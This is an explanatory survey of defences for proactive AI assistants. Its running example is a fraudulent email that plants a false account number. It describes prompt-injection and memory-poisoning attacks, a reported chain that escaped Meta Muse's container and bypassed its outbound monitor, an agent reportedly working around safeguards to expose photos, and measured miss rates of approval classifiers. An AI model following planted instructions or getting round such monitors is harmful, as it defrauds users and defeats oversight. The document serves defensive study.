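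The labels also need enough detail. Much of what a good assistant should remember comes from other people, such as a friend's new phone number or a changed flight time. OpenClaw's "untrusted" label applies to both a genuine notice from the restaurant and a fraudulent one. To tell them apart at the time of payment, the system needs the sender's address, the date and a record of whether anyone has confirmed the account through a source the sender does not control.

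### Review and expiry

Holding new memories for review would let the user reject the account number before the assistant relies on it. OpenClaw leaves most review until after memories are saved. It stores the previous version of MEMORY.md and lists the changes in a human-readable file. This avoids interruptions but helps only users who open the file.

Reviewing memories before they are saved demands the user's attention every day, and the user may approve "The restaurant takes group deposits to account 4471" because it sounds right. The assistant would have to show the source alongside the sentence, in this case an email from a sender who has never written before. Limiting advance review to account numbers, addresses and security settings would reduce the burden, but could miss other kinds of harmful claims.

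Expiry removes old memories or gives them less weight. OpenClaw's memory search multiplies a result's score by a factor that halves every 30 days. After a month the fraudulent note would have about half its original weight, but it could still rank first if no other note mentioned the restaurant's account. Deleting it after two weeks would prevent the later payment, but not one requested before then. A general two-week limit would also make the assistant forget a guest's allergy. Setting different limits for different types of information avoids some of these problems. For an account number, the assistant could keep the note but ask for fresh confirmation after a set period.

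### Deleting what came from a bad source

Even if the user discovers the fraud and deletes the original email, the claim may remain in summaries, search indexes and backups. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan* (2026), accepted on 25 August, reports that after one round of merging there was no reliable way to trace a memory back to its source sessions. OpenClaw now uses code to record those sessions, and a merged memory keeps the origins of everything that went into it.

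The "memory forget" command uses these records to remove memories derived from a session, participant or type of source that the user selects, along with their index entries and backups. The user can preview the result first. OpenClaw also stops later processing from reading the same sessions back into memory.

The command deletes an entire memory if any of its sources is on the list. This avoids asking a model to remove one person's contribution from a merged sentence, which it might do badly. But deleting the fraudster's claim would also delete the user's genuine note that the restaurant requires a deposit for large groups. The selection works by session, so other useful memories from the same conversation would be deleted too.

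The command leaves the original transcripts in place and can miss paraphrases, direct edits to files, and memories that predate the tracking. In the dinner case, the account number might remain in a note that the agent wrote itself. An administrator can exclude future Gmail sessions from the merging process, but the assistant would then learn much less from the user's mail, and an agent in one of those sessions could still edit MEMORY.md directly.

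## Authority to act without a request

Access, permission and intent are separate. Access is what the assistant is technically able to do with the accounts and credentials it holds, permission is what the user has allowed it to do, and intent is what the user wants now. For example, a user may have connected their bank and allowed restaurant deposits in general, then decided this morning not to go to a dinner. The assistant has the access and permission to pay the deposit for that dinner, but the user no longer wants it paid.

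Existing login standards tend to treat access as permission. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets one service act on another for a user, assumes that a person is present to consent, according to *AI Identity* (2026). Developers who apply it unchanged to agents end up either letting the agent reuse the user's token or giving it an overly broad key. If the agent then makes a payment, the bank receives a valid credential but cannot tell who decided to pay. *Artificial Id* (2026) argues that a credential is therefore weak evidence of authorisation. It proposes recording which agent began an action, what the user had delegated to it, and which part of that delegation covered the action.

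Software can check permission against a written rule, but intent is harder to check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that enforcing a policy does not show that the policy matches what the user meant. For example, a rule that allows deposits of up to £100 will allow one for a dinner the user has cancelled by phone.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. The fraudster in the dinner case cannot log in to the user's bank, but the assistant can. If the assistant pays because of the email, the bank's access check correctly accepts the transfer to the fraudster, since it looks like an ordinary transfer from an authorised client.

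*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes indirect prompt injection as an attacker starting an action that is carried out with the user's authority. On this view, filtering hostile text alone treats only the symptom, and addressing the cause requires both limiting the assistant's authority and tracking outside influence.

One remedy is to tie each action to the person whose wish it serves. For a request-driven agent, the user's request provides this link, but a proactive assistant often acts without a request.

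### The missing request

The difficulty can be set out as an argument:

1. The strongest defences fix what an agent may do from a trusted request, before the agent reads anything an outsider could have written.
2. A proactive episode begins with an observation, which someone other than the user may have written.
3. When such a defence needs to fix the plan, it may therefore have no trusted text to work from, so it does not carry over unchanged.

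The first premise holds for much recent work. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) observes that many defences constrain an agent with information fixed from the user's request. *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the user's direct queries are benign. Other designs need no request but offer weaker guarantees. *Agent libOS* (2026) uses no trusted plan and instead checks authority and data flows where the agent calls outside services, so it does not claim to stop untrusted data from redirecting the agent.

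The second premise follows from how a proactive assistant works, although a few observations, such as a low battery, are hard for an outsider to fake. Research on defences rarely covers this situation. Even Wang and colleagues, who study attacks on proactive agents, start with a decision the user has delegated to the agent.

*TopoClaw* (2026) presents an operating system for agents that sends background actions through the same checks as direct commands, and concludes that proactive actions are "intrinsically safe". The same checks can enforce a spending limit in both cases, but a check that compares an action with the user's command cannot work when the user gave no command.

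### Keeping outside text away from the planner

Whether anything could replace the request depends on how these defences use it. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) assume that attackers can fool the model. They argue that once an agent has read untrusted input, the system should make it impossible for that input to trigger a consequential action, and they describe six patterns for doing this.

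| Pattern | How it works | In the dinner case |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The assistant sends a standard confirmation without reading the email |
| Plan then execute | The agent fixes its list of actions before reading outside data | A plan to read the email and update the calendar cannot gain a payment |
| Map-reduce | A separate model handles each document and returns a restricted answer | Each email yields only yes or no to "Does this change a booking?" |
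| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, and another reads outside text | The planner handles the new date without seeing it |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the data | The program extracts the date and updates the entry |
| Context minimisation | The system removes text that it no longer needs | Little effect, since this mainly addresses hostile text in the user's prompt |

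Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email and calendar assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted data. That is reasonable when a user has just typed a command, but it usually fails for a proactive assistant, because the reason to act is in the untrusted data, such as an email that gives a new time for a meeting.

The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models and some conventional software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, but never reads outside text. The quarantined model reads outside text, such as an email, and has no tools. If it finds a new date for a calendar entry, the software stores the date under a name such as `$DATE`. The privileged model can then issue a call that moves the entry to `$DATE`, and the software fills in the value when it runs the call.

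CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, develops this into a full system. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes its main parts:

1. The privileged model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the quarantined model extracts it, and the interpreter stores the result as a variable.
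4. The interpreter attaches capabilities to each variable. These record where the value came from and who may read it.
5. When the program calls a tool, a policy examines the capabilities and allows or blocks the call.

Suppose the user asks the assistant to pay the deposit using the details in the restaurant's email. A simplified program might be:

```
email = find_email("Thursday dinner")
details = quarantined_model("find the amount and account", email)
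pay(details.amount, details.account)
```

If the email contains a hidden instruction to delete Friday's appointments, they are not deleted, because the user's request has fixed the program's list of actions and deletion is not on it. The corresponding limit, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), is that the dual LLM pattern cannot solve tasks in which the untrusted data specifies the required actions.

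### Labels for source and confidentiality

FIDES, a Microsoft system, lets the planner work one step at a time and attaches labels to everything it handles. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value an integrity label and a confidentiality label. The integrity label can list who might have written the value, and the confidentiality label who may read it. When the system combines values $x$ and $y$, the possible writers add up and the permitted readers shrink:

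$$\mathrm{writers}(x,y) = \mathrm{writers}(x) \cup \mathrm{writers}(y)$$

$$\mathrm{readers}(x,y) = \mathrm{readers}(x) \cap \mathrm{readers}(y)$$

Here are the labels for the dinner message, assuming that the user has also written a rule about how to handle bookings.

| Value | Possible writers | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|
| The user's rule | User | Anyone |
| The email, with its new date and account number | Sender | User, sender |
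| A bank statement | Bank | User, bank |
| A reply that confirms the new date | User, sender | User, sender |
| A reply with the bank statement attached | User, sender, bank | User |

Costa and colleagues use two main policies. The first allows a consequential action only if the call and all its arguments come from trusted sources. The second allows information to be sent out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Under the second policy, the assistant could confirm the new date to the sender but would be blocked from attaching the bank statement, even if the email had completely fooled the model.

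The first policy is too strict for most assistants, since it would also block the calendar update, whose new date came from the sender. FIDES can apply the policy to individual arguments. For a message, a developer might require a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the body. In the dinner example, the developer could let an outsider supply the date of a calendar entry but not the account for a payment.

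Labels would still spread quickly if the planner read every email, because all its later output would count as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding a tool result in a variable whenever reading it would lower the trust label of the planner's context. If the planner needs information from the hidden text, it can query a quarantined model and restrict the form of the answer.

In an example from Costa and colleagues that is close to a proactive episode, the user asks the assistant to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model answers yes or no, and the planner sees only that answer. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes directly to the calendar. The emails' senders can therefore influence the plan by only one bit, which is too little to carry an instruction.

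A single bit can still do damage if it triggers a harmful action. If the planner's question is "Should I pay?", a fraudster needs only a yes. The restriction protects the user because the question is about something minor, such as a calendar event, and the developer has to ensure that it is.

Labels also miss information that leaks through what the assistant chooses to do. If it replies to invitations only when the user is free, a sender who gets no reply can infer that the user is busy. FIDES does not prevent such leaks, because Costa and colleagues judged that doing so would block too many useful actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) finds a similar gap in CaMeL when a program skips a branch because of a secret value.

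### Results in 2025 and 2026

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 injections succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The checks also reduced the share of tasks that the agents completed when nobody was attacking:

| | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
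|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The simple averages are 84%, 42% and 50%. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, increased FIDES's average lead over the basic agent from 8% to 16%. Many of the remaining failures were intended. For instance, several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids.

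The zero needs some qualification because the researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so the labels matched the attacks in advance. A real developer has to guess which fields attackers will use. The researchers also reviewed the benchmark's results by hand and did not count attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or breaching confidentiality. That may be fair for a summary of Slack messages, but it is harder to justify when the altered text is an account number.

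The CaMeL paper also reported strong results on AgentDojo, according to *The LLMbda Calculus*. Work in 2026 has mostly tried to reduce the loss of usefulness or extend the approach to longer-running systems. ELBA, the system in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), lets a model that has read untrusted data keep using tools, within limits that depend on the data's labels. It completed about twice as many of AgentDojo's Slack tasks as CaMeL did with policies on. *APPA* (2026) searches for a permitted way to continue after a policy blocks a step. It also describes Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that shows the model the labels and lets it choose between endorsing untrusted data (allowing it to influence a protected decision) and asking a person. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) applies CaMeL to groups of agents, and *SPA* (2026) applies plan-first control to agents that persist across queries.

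### A false account number in an allowed payment

Isolation does not protect the three-line program above from a false parameter, because the user asked for the payment but the account number comes from the email. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent plans in advance, outside data cannot change which actions it takes but can still change the parameters of those actions.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of such attacks. In one case, a buyer's evidence in a dispute lists a refund 175 dollars above the amount in the order record. The agent is supposed to issue a refund, so only the amount is wrong. Across 90 cases and five models, the attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence and 15.4% with Progent, which restricts tool calls with policies that a language model writes. CaMeL reduced the rate to 1.3%,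 because its policies required values such as recipients and amounts to come from trusted fields.

CaMeL also completed only 13.3% of the harmless tasks, compared with 95.3% for an undefended agent. An agent that seldom finishes a task has few chances to make a wrong payment, so part of CaMeL's security comes from inactivity. CaMeL might do better on other tasks, since the researchers wrote its policies themselves and chose tasks that depend on outside content. But much of a proactive assistant's work also depends on such content.

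The benchmark classes content as an injection if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to determine. This definition covers false statements as well as commands. It also fits the deposit example, because a restaurant, unlike a stranger, may say where to send its money. But in every test case, the user names the record or procedure that settles the question. The user has named neither in the dinner email example, so the assistant must first work out whether the sender is the restaurant.

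Even a correct label doesn't show that a value is true. If someone has broken into the restaurant's mailbox, the sender's address is genuine and the account is false. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions*, therefore ask how many independent parties an attacker would have to corrupt. For each statement $i$ that supports a value, let $D_i$ be the set of parties any one of which could remove that statement if corrupted. The measure is the size of the smallest set $X$ that includes a member of every $D_i$:

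$$m = \min\{|X| : X \cap D_i \neq \varnothing \text{ for all } i\}$$

Suppose the account number appears in the email, in an attached invoice and on a booking site that copied it from the restaurant's mail. Whoever controls the restaurant's mailbox controls all three, so $m = 1$. A matching number on a paper receipt from last year would raise $m$ to 2.

If a payment requires two independent sources to agree, an attacker who corrupts one can stop the payment but cannot redirect it. The correct payment can go through despite one corrupted source only if there are at least three sources. Such corroboration is uncommon even in official records. Pandey and colleagues examined 70,966 people and organisations on sanctions lists and found that only about 15% had three or more independent authorities behind the listing.

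Pandey and colleagues prove that when a new account number comes from a single source, as it usually does, no rule can guarantee a safe payment without a trusted anchor. Their anchor requires the account to match the payee's name at the bank and to be on a list approved beforehand. When they removed the list, a fraudster's account under a matching name passed the check. In the dinner case, the restaurant's new account would fail the two-part check even if the change were genuine, so the assistant would have to ask the user.

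### Can standing instructions replace the request?

A standing instruction gives the system trusted text before any email arrives. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* describes a similar arrangement in OpenClaw, whose heartbeat takes its list of checks from a file named HEARTBEAT.md. A user can write a more exact rule, such as "When the address that confirmed a booking sends a new date for it, move the calendar entry and tell me." A system like CaMeL could turn this rule into a program in advance and run it whenever a matching email arrived.

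A typed trigger is even stricter. It reduces each email to a few fields in a fixed format, such as a booking number and a date, and passes only those to the planner, so the planner never receives a sentence that could contain an instruction.

The reply succeeds for actions of this kind because the user wrote the rule, the plan comes from the rule, and the email supplies only a date. The argument about the missing request therefore does not show that unrequested action is always unsafe. How well the reply works depends on how much the instruction specifies.

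The instruction "Deal with anything urgent in my inbox" is trusted text, but it lets whoever sends the next urgent email choose the assistant's actions. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a harmless example of the same mechanism, in which a user tells an agent to follow a recipe and so makes the recipe's instructions legitimate, including the oven temperature. A vague standing instruction gives the same legitimacy to instructions from every sender.

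An exact rule has the opposite drawback, because it covers only what the user foresaw. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that a system is not proactive if a fixed trigger, like a thermostat's threshold, determines whether, when and how it acts. The dinner rule is close to such a trigger. An assistant following it would move Thursday's booking but ignore an email saying the restaurant had closed down.

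Rules can also become outdated. *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that an action the user authorised last week may no longer be permitted today, and describes the triggers of always-on agents as barely studied. The sender of a triggering message also controls when the rule runs. Someone who controls the restaurant's mailbox could move the booking every hour, though at worst this would make the user's calendar confusing.

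The argument still applies to open-ended help, where the assistant notices something no rule anticipated. In these cases, it can still read data, prepare a draft and propose an action. If it acts only after the user agrees, the agreement replaces the missing request, provided the user can tell what they are agreeing to.

### Designing standing permissions

A standing instruction sets the assistant's tasks, and a standing permission limits the actions it may take. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends that standing permissions be explicit, task-specific and easy to revoke. It also recommends that users know which data they expose, for how long, and which actions need separate confirmation.

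AgentBound, the framework in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), separates long-term permission from the power to act. The owner signs a standing delegation that names the agent, its maximum scope, how often it may run and when the delegation expires. This delegation does not authorize any action on its own. In each cycle, the software uses it to issue a short-lived permission for one task, so someone who stole that permission could use it only briefly.

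The restrictions differ in what they prevent and in how much less helpful they make the assistant. Nobody appears to have measured the loss of helpfulness, so the last column is a judgement.

| Restriction | Example | What it prevents | Help lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read or write | Read mail and calendar, change nothing | Unrequested changes, messages and payments | Moderate: alerts and drafts remain, but nothing happens until the user responds |
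| Recipient | Pay only accounts that the user has confirmed | Payment to a new fraudulent account | Small for regular payees, total for new ones |
| Amount | £50 per payment and £100 per month | Large losses | Small for routine purchases, large for travel or deposits |
| Duration | Until the end of the month | Use of a permission the user has forgotten | Small, apart from renewals |
| Trigger | Act only on mail from the address that confirmed the booking | Action on messages from unknown senders | Large: the assistant cannot act on events that the user did not foresee |

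Restricting who can be paid matters most against the false account number. A limit on the amount only reduces the loss, and it must cover the total as well as each payment, or the assistant could make twenty payments of £50 in one night. A time limit doesn't stop a fraudulent email that arrives while the permission is valid, but it does deal with authority left over after a task ends. *When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals in several coding agents outlast the tasks that justified them, which makes later attacks more likely to succeed.

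The recipient restriction also blocks some legitimate changes. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that this kind of trade-off is unavoidable, because an attacker can always construct a context in which a forbidden flow of information looks legitimate, and a defender who tightens the rules will block some legitimate flows.

The assistant loses less of its usefulness if each action has its own restrictions. The user might let it move any booking they made themselves when mail from the original address gives a new date. They might also let it draft replies to anyone but send them only to known contacts, and pay only confirmed accounts. If the dinner email came from the original address, the assistant would update the calendar at once and could confirm the new date. It would then leave the deposit unpaid and tell the user that nobody has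 confirmed the account named in the email.

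## Where permission checks sit and what each can see

A developer can check a rule such as "pay only confirmed accounts" at any of five positions between when the dinner email arrives and when the deposit is transferred. The check's position determines what evidence is available to it and what it is too late to prevent.

| Position | What it can observe | What it cannot know | What has already happened |
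|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or connector | The source of the data and, for email, the sender's address | What the assistant will do with the data | Nothing inside the assistant |
| Context assembly | The text about to enter the model, with any source labels | Which action the text will lead to | Software has collected the message and may have stored it |
| Tool call | The function and its arguments, such as £200 to account 4471 | Who owns the account, without another record | The model has read the email and any private data it looked up |
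| Credential use | The service that the call wants to use, and with what authority | Why the assistant wants to use it | The assistant has formed the call, and earlier checks have passed it |
| Network exit | The destination, and the content if the check can decrypt it | Whether a permitted destination is serving an attacker | Any changes inside the machine, such as deleted files or false memories |

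Only a check at the sensor or connector can keep data from the assistant altogether. If the connector excludes a folder, its contents stay private even when an attacker manipulates the model. But the user sets these rules when linking the account, before anyone knows which messages will matter.

During context assembly, software can drop a suspicious email, label it as untrusted or hide it in a variable, as FIDES does. This decision can't take into account what the model will later do with the text. For example, "The deposit now goes to account 4471" is harmless if the assistant only reports it to the user as the sender's claim.

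A check on the tool call can compare the amount and the account number with the standing permission and the original booking.

At the credential stage, a separate component attaches the password or access token after the model has formed the call. Anthropic notes that credentials can't leak from an agent's sandbox, the restricted environment it runs in, if they never enter it. Microsoft says that without this separation, code written by the model can often find the platform's secrets by reading a single file. Hiding a credential prevents its theft, but an attacker can still trick the assistant into misusing its access, which is known as the confused deputy problem.

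A check at the network exit also covers programs that bypass the assistant's usual tools, such as a script the model has written. Microsoft describes an incident in which an agent sent customer data out in a text-recognition request, although its prompt forbade this, and no network rule blocked the request. Microsoft now runs model-written code in a small virtual machine that blocks outgoing connections by default, and the model can't change that setting. Such a block would not stop the deposit, because the payment goes through the user's bank, which the network rules have to allow.

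### Complete mediation

Complete mediation is the principle that a system should check every access to every protected object. Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 for conventional computer systems. A strict check on the payment tool achieves little if the assistant can also pay by opening the bank's website in a browser.

Gaps in permission checks often come from features that nobody thought of as actions. EchoLeak, for example, got data out through the software that displayed Copilot's answer. Users also create gaps to avoid interruptions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any Python or Node program run, and such a program can do almost anything the user can.

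Some systems deliberately skip permission checks on reads, because checking every read takes time and computing power. This is reasonable for a coding agent working on one project. In a personal assistant, it would let a background task open a bank statement unchecked, so only later checks could keep the contents from leaking.

### The gap between checking and executing

A check can be correct and still fail if something changes before the action runs. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It could affect the deposit as follows:

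1. The assistant proposes paying the contact "Restaurant".
2. The check looks up the contact, finds the account from the original booking and allows the payment.
3. A background task reads the fraudulent email and changes the account number in the contact.
4. The payment tool looks up the contact again and pays the fraudster.

The developer can close this gap by having the check pass the account number, instead of the contact's name, to the payment tool. The tool should accept only the values that the check examined, and any change to them should trigger a new check. Permission for a particular payment should also expire quickly, because the user may change their mind before the tool makes the payment, for instance if they cancel the dinner.

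Programs raise the same problem, because a check that examines only the command "run cleanup.py" misses what the file will contain when it runs, which determines what the command does. Claude Code's automatic reviewer therefore examines the contents of a file that the agent has written and is about to run. It also receives a code repository's current state before a command that could discard unsaved work there.

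### Meta Muse as a worked example

Muse combines checks at several of these positions. Its design assumes that the agent may be under attack, according to Sheasha (2026), in *How We Built Safety Into Muse*, a launch-day post by a Meta vice-president. The main parts are:

1. Virtual machine (VM). Each user has a separate simulated computer on Meta's servers, which holds the agent and the user's data.
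2. Runtime cell. Within the VM, a container isolates the agent, its working files and its tools. Administrator rights inside the container give no such rights outside it, and filters limit what programs there can ask the operating system to do.
3. Safety services. Other models and classifiers run outside the container. They inspect what goes into and comes out of the main model, looking for prompt injection among other threats.
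4. Credential store. A separate service holds the real passwords and access tokens, while the agent works with stand-ins. The system substitutes the real ones only at the network boundary, as AI Central's *Zuckerberg’s Persistent Assistant* explains. Meta says that Muse can't see even the passwords users type into its browser.
5. Sentinel. This separate agent controls outgoing traffic. Nothing Muse does reaches the internet without Sentinel's approval, and it asks the user for permission when needed.
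6. One-time cards. Link, a payment service from Stripe, generates a new card number for each approved purchase, so the agent never handles the user's real card.

Suppose the dinner email reaches Muse with a link to a page for paying the deposit by card. The safety services can examine the email before the model reads it. If they find nothing wrong, the agent may fill in the payment form, and Muse should then ask the user before paying. A one-time card prevents the fraudster from learning the real card number or charging the card again. The first payment still goes to the fraudster if the user approves it, and the card doesn't help if the deposit is paid by bank transfer.

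At launch, Meta also promised a Confidential VM for later in 2026. It would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds, so Meta could not read the contents. The Blaze's *This cute new personal assistant can help run your life* (2026) still described it as a future product on 5 October, and Meta appears not to have released it by early December. For now, Meta limits what its employees may read by policy, not by encryption. The planned encryption would not stop an attacker whose code is already running inside the VM, because the agent needs readable data to work.

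### Flaws found in Muse

AI Central relays a Reuters report that Meta employees testing Muse as late as launch week had mixed results. In one case the agent worked around its safeguards and exposed personal iCloud photos, and in another its monitoring switched off by itself without explanation. Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, told Reuters that some mistakes were unavoidable, but that protecting users and their data had guided the whole design.

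Koebler (2026) reports in *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* that engineers also found ways for Muse to escape from its virtual machine. According to a Meta source and internal documents, at least one flaw could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive company databases. Repairs began on 27 August, according to an internal post, less than two weeks before the launch on 8 September. The work included restricting which network addresses the machines could contact. The source complained of "half-baked protections", while Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe, secure and private. Koebler notes that a security push before a major launch is not necessarily unusual.

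Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* that an outside researcher then found a flaw that could have given an attacker access to a user's virtual machine. Meta first rated it SEV-2, the third-highest of its five severity levels. A Meta spokesperson said in Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%* that the company had miscategorised the flaw and later lowered it to SEV-3. To exploit it, an attacker had to trick the user into asking Muse to process a link and then clicking "allow" on a prompt with a security notice. Meta responded by making the warning more prominent.

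Meta's reply is a fair reason to lower the rating, but it also means the last barrier was a person's click. If a proactive assistant opened links in new email by itself, the attacker could skip the first trick and would need only that person's click.

In November, Meta disclosed more findings from its bug bounty programme. By then it had paid about 1.2 million dollars for 64 valid reports, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*. The largest award was for a flaw in an authentication check on test machines. The check accepted any request with a particular header, because a local program added that header. A system migration then introduced a second program that added it, and requests from outside began to carry the header too. The check still ran as designed, but its result no longer showed where a request came from.

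Two other findings involved checks at earlier positions. A malicious web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool and got the agent to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. Specially formatted text also got one-time codes past the filter meant to hide them from the agent. Meta says it has fixed the flaws and that its classifiers now detect the browsing attack and 100 variations of it. eWEEK points out that nobody has independently confirmed the improvement and that Meta gave no false-positive rate.

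The most instructive attack came from the security researchers NebuSec, whose work TechRadar's *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (2026) describes:

1. The researchers got Muse to export a malicious web page as a document. A flaw in this process let them run their own code inside the agent's container.
2. A weakness in how Sentinel handled outgoing requests let them send conversations and stored memories to an outside server. They could also alter what Muse remembered about the user.
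3. They then exploited the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, to leave the container and gain full control of the user's VM.
4. From there they could read the login credentials hidden from Muse and bypass Sentinel's restrictions.

Meta had fixed the flaws before NebuSec published, and there is no evidence that criminals used them. NebuSec did not reach other users' machines. But the attack shows the weakness of putting the agent, Sentinel and the credential store on one virtual machine. A container shares its kernel with the system around it, so one kernel flaw can defeat several checks at once.

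Suppose each of two checks misses 5% of attacks. If they fail independently, both miss only 0.25%. If one attack in a hundred uses a flaw that disables both, the combined miss rate rises to about 1.25%, or

$$0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05^2 \approx 0.0125$$

Putting Sentinel and the credentials on another machine would force the attacker to find a second flaw. Microsoft's design partly provides this separation, because the components that set policy and handle credentials share no file system with the agent's code.

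### A model as the gate: Claude Code's auto mode

Fixed rules work for payees and amounts, but they can't list every harmful command that a general-purpose agent might run. Auto mode therefore gives most approval decisions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to a language model. It became the default on several paid plans in August 2026. In October, Anthropic said it would also become the default in most of its Claude apps, so the approach now reaches beyond programming. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process:

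1. File reads, searches and edits within the project go ahead without a call to the classifier.
2. For other actions, the classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and leans towards blocking.
3. If this first pass flags the action, the model reasons about it at length and makes the final decision.
4. A blocked action goes back to the agent with the reason, and the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the system falls back to asking the user. In a mode without a user interface, it stops.
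5. When a tool returns content, a separate probe scans it for hostile instructions before the agent reads it. If the probe finds any, it adds a warning but still passes the content on.

Auto mode also has hard denials, which are categories of action the classifier should never approve, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party. To proceed, the user must leave auto mode or run the command personally, so a vague instruction can't override the rule. But the model still has to recognise that an action falls into one of these categories, whereas a spending limit in ordinary code has no such uncertainty.

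The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations, which might bias the classifier toward approval, and tool results, where hostile text usually enters. As a result, the classifier can't determine where a value came from. In the dinner case, it would receive the payment to account 4471 but not the email that supplied the number.

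Anthropic tested the two stages on 10,000 real actions by its employees, 52 real cases in which the agent had gone too far, and 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. All the figures in the table are error rates.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed | Data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the interruptions but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17% is about nine of the 52 cases, so it is a rough estimate. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, a user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the code's history. Anthropic later hardened the classifier against attacks designed by Apollo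 Research, an AI safety company, and the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

Consent would be harder to judge in a proactive assistant, because there may be no user message to consult. Anthropic tried a version of the classifier that received only tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it also blocked actions users had clearly asked for. A similar gate in a proactive assistant might also block much of the help the user wants if it has no requests or standing instructions to refer to.

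### The commissioned injection test

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside company, to test resistance to indirect prompt injection. The testers used 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one 10 times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Model and mode | Attacks that succeeded |
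|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models, no permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, automatic review in OpenAI's Codex | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, full access in Codex | 19.03% |

The comparison is weak evidence of how much auto mode itself contributes. If the 0.09% covers the same three models, it corresponds to two successes in 2,160 attempts, so the classifier had almost nothing to stop. Most of the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the models' own resistance. The effect of a permission check is clearer in Codex, where automatic review cut successful attacks by more than two-thirds.

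Anthropic paid for the test and published the result, which is a reason for caution even though another company ran it. The testers had developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier model, so every model in the comparison was tested with attacks made for a different model. They tested the versions available on 17 July 2026, and OpenAI has since changed its automatic review. They also replaced both companies' browser tools with their own, so the test excluded any protections built into those tools.

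The test covered coding agents working on a user's task. It did not cover assistants that start running when a message arrives, or false statements that would send an intended payment to the wrong account. Zero successes in 72 scenarios is strong evidence of resistance to the attacks tested, but much weaker evidence about the dinner email.

### Should the checker read the hostile text?

Ying and colleagues published AgentVisor in April 2026. Like auto mode's classifier, it judges tool calls without reading the raw content that may have influenced them. A separate model, the visor, receives the trusted instructions, the user's request, the proposed call and a short structured history of earlier steps. It asks three questions:

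- Does this assistant's role permit the tool?
- Does the user's request, or a legitimate step towards it, support the goal of the call?
- Do the details, such as the recipient, match what the user specified or what earlier steps established?

If an answer is no, the visor sends back the rule the call broke and what the agent may still try, and the agent gets one chance to correct the call. Ying and colleagues report an attack success rate of 0.65% across their tests and an average loss of 1.45% in usefulness compared with no defence. The attacks were fixed, as in the detector comparison, so an attacker who adapts might succeed more often.

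The system runs the corrected call without checking it again, which violates complete mediation. Ying and colleagues found that one correction was enough in the vast majority of cases, and a second check would take more time. For a payment, though, the possible loss far outweighs the time needed to check the new account number.

An attacker can also influence a filtered history. If the assistant has already saved account 4471 as the restaurant's, the number may appear in the history as an established detail. The visor would then compare the payment with the fraudster's own claim.

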